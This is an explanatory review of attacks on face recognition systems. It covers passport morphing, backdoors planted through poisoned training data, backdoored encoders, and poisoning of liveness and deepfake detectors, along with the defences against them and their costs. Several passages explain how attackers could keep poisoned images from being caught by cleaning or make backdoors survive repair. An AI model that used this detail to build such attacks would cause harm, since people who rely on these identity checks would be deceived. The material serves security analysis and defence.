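Here s₁ and s₂ are the morph's similarities to new photographs of the two people. Taking the smaller one means a strong match to one person can't make up for a failure with the other. If the threshold is 0.40, a morph that scores 0.70 and 0.35 fails, while one that scores 0.45 and 0.42 succeeds. NIST's *FATE MORPH* sets the threshold for each algorithm at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000.

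The result also depends on how many photographs of each person the tester uses. Biometric Update's *Morphing attack detection for face biometric spoofs needs more generalization datasets* describes two measures. One counts a morph as successful if it matches any of the probe photographs, while the stricter "fully mated" rate requires it to match all of them. The lenient measure may be closer to the real risk at a gate that allows several attempts.

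ISO/IEC 20059, an international standard from 2025, includes the Morphing Attack Potential, a table that shows what share of morphs match a given number of probes on a given number of face recognition systems. Morphs that match many probes on many systems are the most dangerous, because they can work even when the traveller doesn't know which system a border uses.

All of these rates are averages over a fixed set of morphs. A careful attacker could make dozens, test them on public face recognition networks and submit only the best, so the risk from such an attacker is probably higher than the averages suggest.

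### Why a more accurate matcher can be more vulnerable

NIST's tests show that algorithms with few false non-matches tend to accept more morphs. Ngan sums this up in Biometric Update's *Face morphing threat to biometric identity credentials trustworthiness a growing problem* (2020): "the more accurate the algorithm, the more vulnerable it is to morphing attacks". *FRVT MORPH* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2022) gives figures for several algorithms.

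| Algorithm | FNMR on ordinary photographs | Morphs that matched both people |
|---|---|---|
| cybercore-002 | under 1% | 24% |
| An ordinary matcher | 1.2% | 39% |
| tinkoff-001 | 2.4% | 11% |
| A matcher designed to resist morphs | 11.2% | 4.8% |

Testers set the match threshold from the scores between photographs of different people, while a system becomes more accurate by giving higher scores to photographs of the same person. A morph contains part of that person's face, so its score against their photographs rises too.

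Suppose an old and a new matcher both have a similarity threshold of 0.40, and a morph lies halfway between two people whose embeddings are at right angles. If a live photograph of one of them has a similarity of s to that person's typical embedding, and none to the other person's, its similarity to the morph is:

s × cos 45° ≈ 0.71s

With the old matcher, bad lighting and ten years of ageing might reduce s to 0.50. The photograph still matches a genuine passport, but its similarity to the morph is 0.35, so the morph fails. The old matcher rejects the morph only because it is close to rejecting the real person too. The new matcher is less affected by lighting and ageing, so s is 0.80 and the similarity to the morph is 0.57, which the system accepts.

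The matcher in the table that was designed to resist morphs has the same weakness. It accepted only 4.8% of morphs, but at an airport it would also turn away one genuine traveller in nine. The trade-off isn't exact, though, because Cybercore-002 missed fewer genuine matches and accepted fewer morphs than the ordinary matcher, so design and training make some difference.

Progress against morphs has been slow. At a workshop in May 2026, Ngan showed results for Cognitec, Idemia, Innovatrics, Neurotechnology and ROC, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*. Their algorithms' miss rates had fallen markedly over seven years, but their vulnerability to morphs had fallen little, if at all. Annalisa Franco of the University of Bologna was somewhat more hopeful at the same workshop. Early results with the Morphing Attack Potential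 suggest that recognition systems are getting better at resisting morphs, but the morphs are improving too.

Twins and siblings cause a related problem. Grother and colleagues used algorithms from Idemia and Paravision to compare photographs of Ngan and her sister. Both algorithms declared a match, with scores that fewer than one in about two million pairs of strangers would reach. To tell sisters apart, a matcher would have to give a low score to a face that is very similar but not the same. It would need the same ability to reject a morph. NIST hopes that morphing "may naturally go away" if developers solve the problem of twins.

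### Who takes the passport photograph

Passport offices can keep most morphs out by controlling how they get the photo. If an official takes the photo at the counter and the camera sends it straight to the agency, the applicant never has a file to alter. Ngan and Grother consider this the most trustworthy method. Where it isn't practical, they suggest certified photographers, secure photo booths or a protected phone app, all of which they trust less. For example, an unattended booth could photograph a morph on a tablet screen unless it checks that a real face is present.

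Norway and Sweden take applicants' photographs live, and Finland and France use certified photographers. Estonia had 30 booths in 2023 but also let applicants upload pictures they had taken themselves. In *Estonia´s experiences and implementation*, a presentation from the country's border guard board, Lember (2023) lists morphs among the risks of those uploads.

Since 1 May 2025, photo studios in Germany have had to send pictures for identity documents electronically through a secure channel, according to the Federal Ministry of the Interior, which cites the risk of forged photographs. The photographer uploads the picture to a secure cloud, and the applicant gets a printed code that lets the authority download it. Applicants can instead use a machine at the office for 6 euros, as heise online's *Digital photos only* explains. About 9,000 of the government's machines were expected to be in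 place by the end of 2025, according to a presentation published by ICAO (2025), the UN's aviation agency. The ministry expects that well over 90% of the responsible offices will eventually offer photographs on site.

Under the German rule, the applicant no longer handles the photo file, but a studio still does before uploading it. A dishonest or careless photographer could send a morph through the secure channel. Fraunhofer IGD's *Digital Passport Photos Offer Better Protection* also warns that digital photographs alone aren't enough to stop morphing, though the institute develops detection software and so has an interest in saying this.

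Grother and colleagues wrote in 2024 that US passport applicants could mail in a printed photograph, which the passport office then scanned. Printing and scanning can hide the traces of a morph. In 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio described a plan to let people take their passport photographs remotely. Biometric Update's *US passport photo plan points to new layer of remote biometric verification* notes that Rubio did not say how the system would tell a live applicant from a manipulated picture. A secure app that controls the camera might be safer than a mailed print, but an app that accepts any uploaded file would still let applicants submit altered images.

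One country's rules also protect only the passports it issues, while border gates have to read passports from every country. Grother and colleagues say that requiring live photographs would be effective only if all countries did it. Even then, the requirement wouldn't affect morphs that passport offices have already approved. A ten-year passport issued with a morph in April 2025, just before the German rule took effect, would remain valid until 2035.

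## What happens when altered images enter the training data?

An altered image in a training set can change the network itself, so it can affect faces the attacker has never photographed, whereas a morph on a passport misleads border gates about two people. Most research on this kind of poisoning deals with backdoors.

### How a network learns a backdoor

Suppose a company trains a network to recognise its staff, and an attacker adds 50 photographs of different strangers, all wearing the same unusual glasses and all labelled as the chief executive. Training penalises the network for each of these photographs it doesn't assign to the chief executive. The faces have little in common, so the easiest way to lower the penalty on all 50 is to link the glasses to that name. No other photograph contradicts the link, because nobody else in the data wears those glasses. After training, anyone who puts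 them on should pass as the chief executive.

Accuracy tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor, since ordinary test photographs don't contain the trigger. A common accessory would be a less effective trigger. If hundreds of correctly labelled training photographs showed staff in plain black sunglasses, linking sunglasses to the chief executive would increase the model's training penalty on all those photographs.

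In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) added about 50 poisoned images to a training set of some 600,000, and the trigger worked more than 90% of the time. When the trigger was one particular picture instead of a pattern that anyone could wear, five poisoned images were enough. The attacker knew neither the network nor the rest of the training data.

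*Trembling triggers* (2020) points out that researchers had tested such backdoor attacks with identical triggers in training and in use. Real glasses look different as the lighting and angle change, so the practical risk depends on how much variation the backdoor tolerates. Chen, Liu and colleagues did report physical attacks. In one, a pair of ordinary reading glasses triggered the backdoor for different people and from different angles, while other glasses did not.

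### False labels and true labels

The 50 photographs in the example have false labels, and anyone who knows the chief executive could spot them. An attacker can avoid this by putting the trigger on photographs that really show the chief executive. The labels are then correct, but the network is much less likely to learn the trigger, because it can already recognise the face.

Attackers can compensate by poisoning more images, by choosing them carefully, or by weakening the features the network would otherwise rely on. *WICKED ODDITIES* studies how to choose the images when the attacker supplies only the target person's pictures and knows nothing about the network or the other people in the training set. Someone who contributes photographs of themselves to a collection could be such an attacker.

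In *DeepPoison*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) hid one person's features in pictures of another. In their test on the LFW face dataset, they added features of Ted Williams to pictures of Abdulaziz Kamilov. The altered pictures look slightly degraded but have no visible glasses or watermark. An ordinary, unaltered photograph then triggers the attack, so the attacker doesn't have to wear anything special. With 7% of the training images poisoned, the attack succeeded in up to 91.74% of attempts.

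That result comes from tests on LFW and another face collection, CASIA, with one pair of people in each. The attack might work less well on other pairs. In a test on handwritten digits, it worked better when the two digits looked alike, and the same may be true of faces.

### Why an embedding network is harder to backdoor

The network in the staff example is a classifier with one output for each employee. A face recognition system discards those outputs and compares the faces of people who weren't in the training set. A backdoor that links a pair of glasses to one person in the training set is therefore of little use if that person never enrols. The backdoor has to move the embeddings of faces with the trigger close enough to someone in the gallery to produce a match.

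In *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems*, Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier attacks on classifiers don't address this problem. In one of their tests, they trained an ArcFace network to tell 100 people apart, with a hat as the trigger. On new people from LFW, at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, the network missed 57% of ordinary same-person pairs and about half of the matches that the trigger should have produced. The failure is partly due to the small number of people in training. With five people, the network missed 99% of the ordinary pairs, so a classifier trained on many thousands might do much better. Voth and colleagues' own attack uses a custom loss function, so the attacker must control the training.

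Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Survivability of Backdoor Attacks on Unconstrained Face Recognition Systems*, found that poisoned training data alone is enough to plant a backdoor in a face recognition network. They took five networks of different designs, each trained with an angular-margin loss, and trained them further on data that included images altered with a trigger pattern. One trigger was a square of random colours covering about 2% of the face crop, and another was a faint wave pattern over the whole face. When they gave 5% of the images the trigger and the label of one target person, different people with the trigger matched each other in nearly 100% of comparisons. Accuracy on ordinary photographs hardly changed.

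This backdoor makes triggered faces match one another, so an accomplice still has to enrol while wearing the trigger, as in the enrolment attacks on networks without a backdoor. The 5% rate may also be easy to notice. The training set, MS1MV2, has about 5.8 million photographs of 85,000 people, an average of 68 each. If the 5% rate is taken literally, a simple count of photographs per name would show 290,000 under one name.

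### A master key for every account

A backdoor would not need an accomplice if it made one face match everybody. In *A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification*, Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) built such a backdoor into a network that decides whether two photographs show the same person. In 1% of the training pairs, they replaced one photograph with a picture of the attacker and labelled the pair "same person". They trained the network on pictures of 8,077 people and tested it on other people. They report a high success rate, even with new pictures of the attacker.

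The attack doesn't carry over well to networks that compare embeddings by angle. By the 1/√n rule for bridge images, an embedding can have a cosine similarity of at least 0.30 with at most 11 people whose own embeddings are all at right angles:

1/0.30² ≈ 11.1

Real embeddings are not exactly at right angles to each other, but a single point still can't be near every face in a large and varied gallery. Guo and colleagues' network doesn't have this limit because it subtracts one photograph's list of features from the other's, and further layers learn what to conclude from the differences. For example, the network could give the attacker's face an extreme value in one feature and learn to treat the resulting large difference as a match.

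When Le Roux and colleagues tried to make triggered faces match ordinary ones in angular-margin networks, the success rate never exceeded 15.2%. The highest rates came from the networks that had learned their normal task least well. In some of these attempts, the researchers put the trigger on random photographs and shuffled the labels. The triggered faces rarely matched ordinary people but matched each other in 95.5% to 100% of comparisons. Random labels don't train the network to distinguish one triggered face from another, so it probably learned to ignore the face and give all the triggered images similar embeddings.

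### Poisoning the steps before recognition

An attacker can also poison the networks that prepare or check a photograph before recognition. Le Roux and colleagues trained a face detector on images in which every face with the trigger had landmarks rotated by 30 degrees. The detector learned to misplace the landmarks whenever the trigger appeared, so alignment produced badly tilted crops. The recognition network had no backdoor, but it often matched tilted crops of different people. The attack's highest overall success rate, after detection, a check for a live person and recognition, was 93.4%.

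The live check can block an attack on the recognition network. It let through only about 20% of faces with a small patch, so the rest never reached the backdoored recognition network. The wave pattern was more successful in one system, where 79.4% of triggered faces passed the check and the overall success rate reached 71.3%.

Live checks have their own training data, which an attacker can also poison. Le Roux and colleagues put a trigger on pictures of printed or replayed faces and labelled them "live". At a poisoning rate of 10%, the trained check accepted 99.9% to 100% of fake presentations with the trigger.

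In *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods*, Iwamatsu, Ito and Aoki (2025) kept the labels correct but needed far more poisoned pictures. They hid features of one chosen fake presentation in pictures of live people. The detector accepted that fake as live every time only after they replaced 50% or 60% of the live training pictures, depending on the detector. An attacker who could replace that many would practically control the dataset. In one of these tests, the detector's average error also rose from 12.7% to 19.1%. On another collection, the fake succeeded only 43% of the time after they replaced 80% of the live pictures.

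Unlike face recognition systems, deepfake detectors decide whether a picture is a computer-made forgery. Yuan, Dong and Li (2025), in *Where the Devil Hides*, consider a data provider who poisons a collection and then sells the trigger. A network uses a secret passcode to generate a different, nearly invisible pattern for each picture. In the main false-label test, 10% of the real faces carried patterns from the secret passcode and the label "fake". Another 50% of the real faces carried patterns from other passcodes and kept the correct label, which taught the detector to respond only to patterns from the secret passcode.

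The correct passcode made eight detectors classify a real face as fake in 98.8% to 100% of cases, while wrong passcodes worked at most 2.2% of the time. Such a backdoor would let someone discredit a genuine photograph. Yuan and colleagues give the poisoning rate as 5%, because only half of the collection is real. Including the decoys, up to 30% of all the images were altered.

They also tested an attack with true labels, in which the pattern suppresses the signs that a detector uses to tell real faces from fake ones. This makes the detector more likely to rely on the pattern instead. The success rate was 90.1% to 97.7%, slightly lower than with false labels.

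### A backdoor in a supplied face encoder

Some developers now start from an encoder, a network trained on unlabelled photographs to produce embeddings. One common training method, self-supervised learning, crops and recolours each photograph in two different ways and trains the network to give both versions similar embeddings. A developer can download such an encoder and train a small classifier on its embeddings.

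Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *FIDA*, show how a supplier could sell an encoder with a backdoor. The attacker starts with a clean encoder f and trains a copy, f′, on 24,939 faces and ten reference pictures of the target group. The main trigger is a pair of thickened, darkened eyebrows. Training minimises the sum:

−s(f′(T(x)), f′(r)) − s(f′(r), f(r)) − s(f′(x), f(x)) + s(f′(T(x) + noise), f′(T(x)))

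Here s is cosine similarity, x an ordinary face, T(x) the same face with the trigger, and r a reference picture. The first term brings triggered faces close to the target group. The second and third keep the reference pictures and ordinary faces near their original embeddings, so the encoder still works normally. The last term makes a triggered face's embedding change under added noise, because some defenses detect backdoors by finding embeddings that stay unusually stable.

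In the tests, the victim trained a classifier on clean, correctly labelled pictures to sort faces into five racial categories. The classifier put 99.82% of faces with the trigger in the attacker's chosen category. Excluding faces that already belonged to that category barely changed the result. Accuracy on ordinary faces was 76.92%, compared with 76.29% for the clean encoder. Red lips and glasses also worked as triggers in over 96% of cases, and a beard in 82%.

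Besides classifying people by race, the team tested recognition by using cosine similarity to search a gallery. The table shows how often the results included the right person for ordinary probes, and someone from the target group for triggered ones.

| Encoder | Right person first | Right person in first five | Target group first | Target group in first five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 50.88% | 75.00% | 11.67% | 48.67% |
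| With backdoor | 43.88% | 69.38% | 55.83% | 93.50% |

The backdoor clearly pulls triggered faces towards the target group. The results don't show that an attacker could pass as a particular person, since any member of the group counted as a success. The clean encoder ranked the right person first only half the time in a search of about 90 people, so it was far weaker than a working face recognition network. The triggers were digital, and strong blur or JPEG compression made them much less effective.

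### What access the attacks require

The smallest amounts of poison don't always belong to the most realistic attacks, because some of them require much more control over the training.

| Attack | What the attacker must control | Images altered |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, Liu and colleagues | A few labelled images added to the training set | About 0.008% |
| *DeepPoison* | Training images, plus access to the network's feature extractor | 7% |
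| Le Roux and colleagues, matching triggered faces | Training images, plus an accomplice who enrols with the trigger | 5% |
| Yuan and colleagues, false labels | A dataset that the developer obtains from others | 5%, plus 25% with decoys |
| Iwamatsu and colleagues | The live pictures in the training set | 50% to 60% of live pictures for full success |
| Guo and colleagues | The whole training process | 1% of pairs |
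| *FIDA* | The encoder that the victim downloads | None of the victim's data |

Chen, Shen and colleagues, who developed the enrolment patch that works without a backdoor, object that attackers usually can't reach a recognition network's training data. This objection is strong for an attacker who has access only to the finished product, but it applies less to an employee who labels photographs, which is the case Chen, Liu and colleagues had in mind. Guo's team and the *FIDA* team assume a dishonest supplier, which is a risk for anyone who buys or licenses a network.

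An outsider might also get images into a collection that developers scrape from the web. The scraper often takes its labels from search results or captions, so someone could post pictures of strangers under the target's name and have the scraper mislabel them. The pictures would have to appear in the search results and get through data cleaning. None of these studies tested that route.

### Which poisoned images cleaning removes

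Developers build many large face collections by searching the web for a list of names and downloading the results. Some of the photographs show the wrong person, so they clean the collection with an existing recognition network. For ArcFace, Deng and colleagues ranked each person's photographs by distance from the person's average embedding, removed those too far away, and checked borderline cases by hand. Another method clusters the photographs under each name and keeps the largest group.

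Suppose the cleaner removes any photograph more than 75 degrees from the average for its name. A typical stranger is about 90 degrees away, and a small trigger shouldn't change that much, so cleaning should remove most of the 50 photographs labelled as the chief executive. An attacker could choose people who already resemble the target. The nearest other person in Deng and colleagues' test was about 67 degrees away on average. If the usual 28-degree variation between photographs is in an unrelated direction, a typical photograph of the look-alike lies at:

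cos 67° × cos 28° ≈ 0.345, an angle of about 70 degrees

The altered image would stay in the collection, though a limit of 65 degrees would remove it. A stricter limit also removes more genuine photographs of people in profile or at an unusual age.

Poisoned images with true labels are much harder to remove this way. If a genuine photograph lies 28 degrees from the person's average and the trigger moves it another 30 degrees in an unrelated direction, the altered photograph ends up about 40 degrees from the average, well inside either limit.

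Attackers therefore face a trade-off. The network learns the trigger strongly from a falsely labeled image because the face doesn't fit the label, but cleaning removes the image for the same reason. Moving the image's embedding closer to the target's would help it survive cleaning, but the network would then rely less on the trigger to match the face to its label. This may be one reason why *DeepPoison*, which blends features, used a far higher share of poisoned images than Chen, Liu and colleagues did, although the tests differ too much for a close comparison.

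*DeepPoison* tested whether poisoned pictures could be removed from training data by clustering their dlib embeddings with DBSCAN. This method easily found the two kinds of poison that Chen, Liu and colleagues had introduced, one with glasses and one with a faint image blended over the face. Pictures poisoned in the same way shared the same addition, so their embeddings formed separate groups. After cleaning, these attacks rarely worked. Clustering mostly missed the pictures from *DeepPoison*'s own attack, which have blended features, and that attack kept a high success rate.

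*MakeupAttack* (Sun, Jing and colleagues, 2024) tries to prevent such groups from forming by using make-up as the trigger and varying its style between training pictures, which spreads out the embeddings. The attacker later wears the style that appeared most often, to keep the backdoor reliable. *From Detection to Correction* (2025) similarly notes that a method for finding outliers among a network's features works poorly against subtle backdoors.

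Whether cleaning removes the poisoned pictures also depends on the network used. Dlib's network had not trained on them, so it still embedded a stranger in glasses as a stranger. Some developers train a network on the uncleaned collection and then use it to clean the same collection. If that network has learned the backdoor, it will place the stranger in glasses close to the chief executive's average, and the cleaner will keep the picture. An insider can avoid the cleaning altogether by adding the poisoned pictures afterward.

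## Which defences hold up?

A system can check for altered photographs when someone uploads them, when the software compares or groups them, or when a developer trains a network on them. Every check also rejects some ordinary photographs. Researchers have rarely tested these checks against an attacker who knows about them.

### Filters at intake

PhotoPrism publishes its intake rules, last updated in October 2026. The app looks for faces in a 720-pixel version of each photograph. It ignores any face smaller than 25 pixels or with a detector confidence score below 65 out of 100. If that leaves no faces, it usually searches again for smaller ones.

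The rules for clustering are stricter. A face needs a score of at least 85 and, with the SFace network, a size of at least 112 pixels in the image that supplies the crop. The app also leaves out any face whose crop it had to enlarge, because enlarging adds no real detail. A face that fails these rules stays in the library but isn't grouped. According to the documentation, which gives no figures, the size rule excludes the most faces in real libraries.

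These rules work well for tiny faces in the background of a group photograph. They are less reliable for blur, since a badly focused portrait can have plenty of pixels and a detector may still give it a high score. PhotoPrism calls raising the minimum score a weak control, because most faces that pass the detector's own cut-off already score highly. Someone could also meet the size requirement by enlarging a small picture in a photo editor before uploading it.

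Apple's recognition network has a confidence branch that estimates whether an embedding is reliable. Apple trained the branch on random crops without faces and on images unlike the network's usual training data, since networks can be overconfident about such images. The branch should catch more kinds of damage than a pixel count can, perhaps including some blurred or upside-down faces. Apple doesn't say how many bad images the branch catches or how many good ones it rejects. Apple also trains the recognition network on blurred, compressed, greyscale and mirrored copies of photographs, which should make mild alterations less harmful.

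A sharp adversarial image can pass all these filters. If a perturbation changes each pixel value by about six levels, as in Huang's attack, the face keeps its size and its landmarks stay in place. The attacker has also moved the embedding close to a real person's, so it is probably far from the cluster of unrecognisable faces and would get a good recognisability score. Apple's branch might detect some perturbations, but Apple doesn't mention training it on any. An attacker with a copy of the network could include the confidence estimate in the gradient calculation and keep it high while moving the embedding.

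### Detecting perturbed faces

A separate network can learn to tell perturbed faces from real ones, but it may recognise only the attacks it was trained on. In *Detecting Adversarial Faces Using Only Real Face Self-Perturbations*, Wang, Xian and colleagues (2023) showed this by training each detector on one attack and testing it on 1,000 faces from every attack. The table shows the share of altered faces each detector caught. PGD, unlike FGSM, takes many gradient steps. TIM is designed to fool networks it was not built on, and Adv-Makeup uses a generative network to add make-up.

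| Attack used in training | FGSM | PGD | TIM | Adv-Makeup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100% | 99.9% | 49.2% | 0% |
| TIM | 71.3% | 85.8% | 93.2% | 0% |
| Adv-Makeup | 22.1% | 19.9% | 23.2% | 98.5% |

Wang and colleagues then trained a detector without any examples of attacks. They altered half of a set of real photographs with three kinds of random pattern: noise in single pixels, noise in small blocks, and soft-edged patches of colour around the eyes, nose and mouth. The detector learned to separate the altered photographs from the untouched ones. It scores each of 49 areas in a grid and uses the score of the most suspicious one, so averaging over the rest of the face can't hide a small patch.

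The measure of success was the AUC, the chance that the detector gives a random altered face a higher suspicion score than a random real one. Guessing gives 50%. For eight gradient attacks, the AUC was at least 99.7% on LFW and between 91.7% and 99.7% on CelebA-HQ, a more varied collection of celebrity pictures. For two attacks that use generative networks, it was 96.6% and 89.7%.

A detector with an AUC above 90% can still miss most attacks at a tolerable false alarm rate. Suppose the suspicion scores of real and altered faces follow bell curves of equal width. If the operator accepts false alarms on 1% of real photographs, a detector with an AUC of 99.7% catches about 94% of altered faces, while one with an AUC of 91.7% catches only about 36%.

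The detector, trained on LFW, also failed to detect altered faces made from CelebA-HQ. An operator could fairly easily retrain it on photographs like their own, because the method needs only real ones. Collecting a representative set would be harder for a service that accepts uploads from anyone.

The ten attacks in the test were existing methods, not adapted to this detector. Its code is public, so an attacker could add its score to the gradient calculation, as they could with Apple's confidence estimate. They might then need a larger or more visible perturbation, but the test doesn't show how much harder the attack would be.

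Developers can also train the recognition network itself on perturbed faces. According to Kilany and Mahfouz, this protects against specific attacks but leaves the network vulnerable to others, and it slows training. Developers can also clean each photograph before recognition, for example with a diffusion model, but this changes genuine photographs too and can make the system reject more of them. Some systems therefore clean only the photographs that a detector has flagged, but then any altered photograph the detector misses reaches the recognition network uncleaned.

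### Detecting morphs

A passport office may have only the photograph an applicant submitted, so its software has to find traces of blending in that one image. A border gate can also compare the passport photograph with a live picture of the traveller. At a workshop in May 2026, NIST's Mei Ngan said one of the leading two-image detectors would catch roughly 72% of morphs while wrongly flagging one genuine photograph in a hundred, according to Biometric Update. Single-image detectors still perform poorly on kinds of morph they weren't trained on.

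The distances between embeddings suggest why even two images may not be enough to detect a morph. If photographs typically lie 28 degrees from a person's average, as in Deng and colleagues' ArcFace test, a genuine passport photograph and a live picture are about 39 degrees apart. A morph halfway between two unrelated people would be about 51 degrees from a live picture of either one. Ten years of ageing or bad lighting could easily push a genuine pair those extra 12 degrees apart. Detectors can also use other evidence, but they face some of the same difficulty as a matcher made stricter to reject morphs.

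Most flagged photographs would probably be genuine. Suppose a passport office receives a million applications, 100 of which contain morphs. If it could use a detector with Ngan's error rates, it would catch 72 morphs and wrongly flag about 10,000 genuine photographs. Staff would have to investigate about 140 flagged photographs for each morph they found.

NIST's *FRVT MORPH report* makes the same point about staff time and says that false detections must be very rare. It adds that a detector with no false detections would be useful even if it missed many morphs. Ngan suggests running detectors in the background for now and investigating flagged cases afterwards, so travellers wouldn't have to wait.

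Attackers can adapt to morph detection as well. Fordham University's *NIST releases article to combat face morph detection* notes that attackers could add or remove visual artefacts to get past the software. The 72% figure doesn't show how often an attacker would succeed after testing many morphs on a copy of the detector.

### Protecting groups and searches

*Enhancing Noise Resilience in Face Clustering via Sparse Differential Transformer* (Zhang, Song and Liu, 2025) proposes a clustering method that compares two images by the distance between them and by how many nearby images they have in common. Checking for shared nearby images can help to expose a bridge image.

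In the simplest version, the similarity of two images is the number of neighbours they share divided by the number that either has, counting each image as its own neighbour. Suppose Anna and Ben each have ten photographs, and one halfway image matches all twenty. Each of Anna's photographs has 11 neighbours, which are her ten photographs and the bridge. The bridge has 21 neighbours, including itself. The similarity between the bridge and one of Anna's photographs is therefore:

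11/21 ≈ 0.52

Any two of Anna's photographs have the same 11 neighbours and a similarity of 1. A cut-off of 0.6 would keep Anna's group together and exclude the bridge. But an attacker who added five near-copies of the halfway image instead of one would raise the similarity between each copy and Anna's photographs to 15/25, or 0.6, which is enough to link the groups again. With a cut-off of 0.8, the attacker would need 30 copies, but the stricter rule would also split up more real people's photographs.

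Zhang and colleagues' more elaborate method uses two networks. One predicts how many neighbours to count for each image. The other, the Sparse Differential Transformer, calculates two sets of weights for the neighbours and subtracts one from the other, which cancels some of the weight on irrelevant neighbours.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on noisy data by raising a random 10%, 20% or 40% of the similarity scores among 584,000 faces by random amounts. Its groups got slightly better as the noise increased, while those of an ordinary transformer got clearly worse. They suggest that the noise raised some scores between photographs of the same person that had been too low. The test is little guide to how the method would handle attacks, because an attacker would raise only the scores that link chosen people. Random additions also did almost no damage in Biggio and colleagues' experiments.

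The same study shows that older methods can fail badly even without an attacker. Its pairwise F-score is higher when a method groups photographs of the same person together and keeps different people apart. The hierarchical method in the table is the single-linkage algorithm SLINK.

| Method | F-score, 584,000 faces | F-score, 5.21 million faces |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 95.46 | 90.08 |
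| DBSCAN | 67.93 | 44.94 |
| Hierarchical | 70.63 | 0.37 |

The last result is probably due to chains of false links that joined many people into one huge group. Apple's median linkage should resist such chains.

PhotoPrism limits bridges in a simpler way, by running DBSCAN only on faces that don't yet belong to a group. If Anna and Ben already have groups, PhotoPrism doesn't rerun DBSCAN on their photographs when a bridge image is added. It compares the new image with the existing groups and assigns it only if the best match is at least 0.01 closer than the next best. An image halfway between Anna and Ben would stay unassigned, but an attacker could get it into Anna's group by placing it slightly closer to her. Resetting the groups removes this protection.

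For searches, *Are You In or Out (of gallery)?* proposes a test of whether the top match is the person in the probe. The test uses the ranks of the matched person's other photographs in the results. If the match is correct, they should also be near the top, perhaps at ranks 2, 3 and 5. If one photograph matched because of a similar beard or expression, the others might be at ranks 40, 200 and 900. A small network learns to distinguish the two patterns.

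With mugshots of African American men and AdaFace embeddings, the test was right 97.74% of the time, compared with 71.35% for a fixed threshold. Half of the searches were for people in the gallery. The researchers set the threshold for one false match in 10,000 searches, which makes the comparison rather unfair. If the threshold achieved that rate, it must have missed about 57% of the people in the gallery, and a looser one would probably have done better.

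The new test held up fairly well on reduced-resolution probes with AdaFace, reaching 93.29% accuracy. On a second collection with an ArcFace network, accuracy fell from about 95% to about 71%. The researchers also trained a separate model for each demographic group and each kind of damage, so a working system would have to identify both before choosing a model.

The researchers did not test any deliberate attacks. The method might expose an altered picture stored under Anna's name, because the attacker's face would match that picture first while Anna's real photographs would rank much lower. It would be less useful against an impostor whose probe lies close to Anna's average embedding, since all her photographs would rank highly. It also can't help when the gallery has only one photograph of each person.

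### Finding poisoned training images

*WICKED ODDITIES* and *MakeupAttack* show how attackers can choose poisoned images that are hard to find, so some researchers have tried using general AI models to look for triggers. *From Detection to Correction* used five vision-language models, which can answer questions about images, to check each picture for anything suspicious, such as a sticker, unnatural make-up or digitally added glasses. A picture counted as poisoned if at least three models flagged it.

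The vote caught all 27 poisoned faces across two samples of 100 pictures, one from LFW and one from PubFig, a collection of celebrity photographs. It wrongly flagged 1.2% of the clean pictures from LFW and 5.6% of those from PubFig. Individual models varied widely in accuracy. On PubFig, Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly flagged 48% of the clean pictures and missed three of the ten poisoned ones, while GPT-4.1 made no mistakes on either collection.

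The test included only 27 poisoned faces, so the true miss rate could be as high as about 11%. In a training set of 5.8 million photographs, such as MS1MV2, these false alarm rates would mean roughly 70,000 to 320,000 wrongly flagged pictures. The team's instructions also mentioned make-up, which was one of the triggers in the test. An attacker who knew about the vote could use ordinary glasses, as Chen, Liu and colleagues did, and make them look natural on people's faces.

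The team altered flagged pictures, rather than discarding them, until a network recognised the correct person. This worked every time. The repair needs the person's correct name and a network trained only on clean pictures. That may be possible when cleaning a labelled collection, but a system used to identify a stranger doesn't have the correct name. If it used the name the stranger claimed, the repair could help an impostor match the claimed identity.

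Zelenkova, Swallow and colleagues (2022), in *Resurrecting Trust in Facial Recognition*, trained a classifier to find poisoned pictures and added noise to the ones it flagged. This reduced a backdoor's success rate to at most 20% and lowered accuracy by at most 2.4%. They tested the defence on AlexNet, which they chose because it was vulnerable; without the defence, the attack worked on it every time. The same attack succeeded only 5.6% of the time on an undefended ResNet with all its layers trained on faces, so the choice of network mattered at least as much as the defence.

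### Removing a backdoor from a finished network

A developer who has bought or downloaded a network can't clean its training data, but can try to repair the network. Fine-tuning trains it further on clean pictures to try to remove its response to the trigger. Pruning removes artificial neurons that stay inactive on clean pictures, since some of them may respond only to the trigger. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) combines the two. Its face example was a network that identified anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as the target. Before any repair, the trigger worked 100% of the time, and the network was 97.8% accurate on ordinary pictures.

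Repairing a backdoored network often leaves part of the backdoor in place or damages normal recognition. *Towards Sample-specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger* (2023) tested fine-tuning and pruning on a network trained on VGGFace2. After fine-tuning with half of the clean training pictures, the backdoor still worked more than 70% of the time. Pruning made the backdoor much less effective but also sharply reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures.

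*Light Can Hack Your Face! Black-box Backdoor Attack on Face Recognition Systems* (2020) reports similar problems in defending against a trigger made of light patterns. Pruning again reduced accuracy on ordinary images. The researchers also tried Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a likely trigger and trains the network to ignore it. The attack's success rate fell but stayed relatively high.

An attacker who knows about these repairs can make a backdoor harder to remove. In *A general approach to enhance the survivability of backdoor attacks*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained networks so that pictures with the trigger activated many of the same neurons as ordinary pictures of the target category. Removing those neurons therefore also damages normal recognition.

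The study tested eight backdoors against eight repair methods, including fine-tuning and pruning. Its survivability score is high if the backdoor still works after the repair, or if the repair damages the network too much for a developer to accept. The average score rose from 39.1% to 62.5%. The tests used everyday objects and traffic signs instead of faces, and the attacker needed control of the whole training process. A dishonest supplier would have that control, but someone who can only add photographs to a collection would not.

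### The cost of a stricter threshold

A stricter threshold works against any attack that has to bring two embeddings close together, and the operator doesn't need to know how the attacker made the image. Amazon's stricter setting, for example, stopped most of Kim and colleagues' generated faces. In verification with good photographs, accurate algorithms can use a stricter threshold and still lose few genuine matches.

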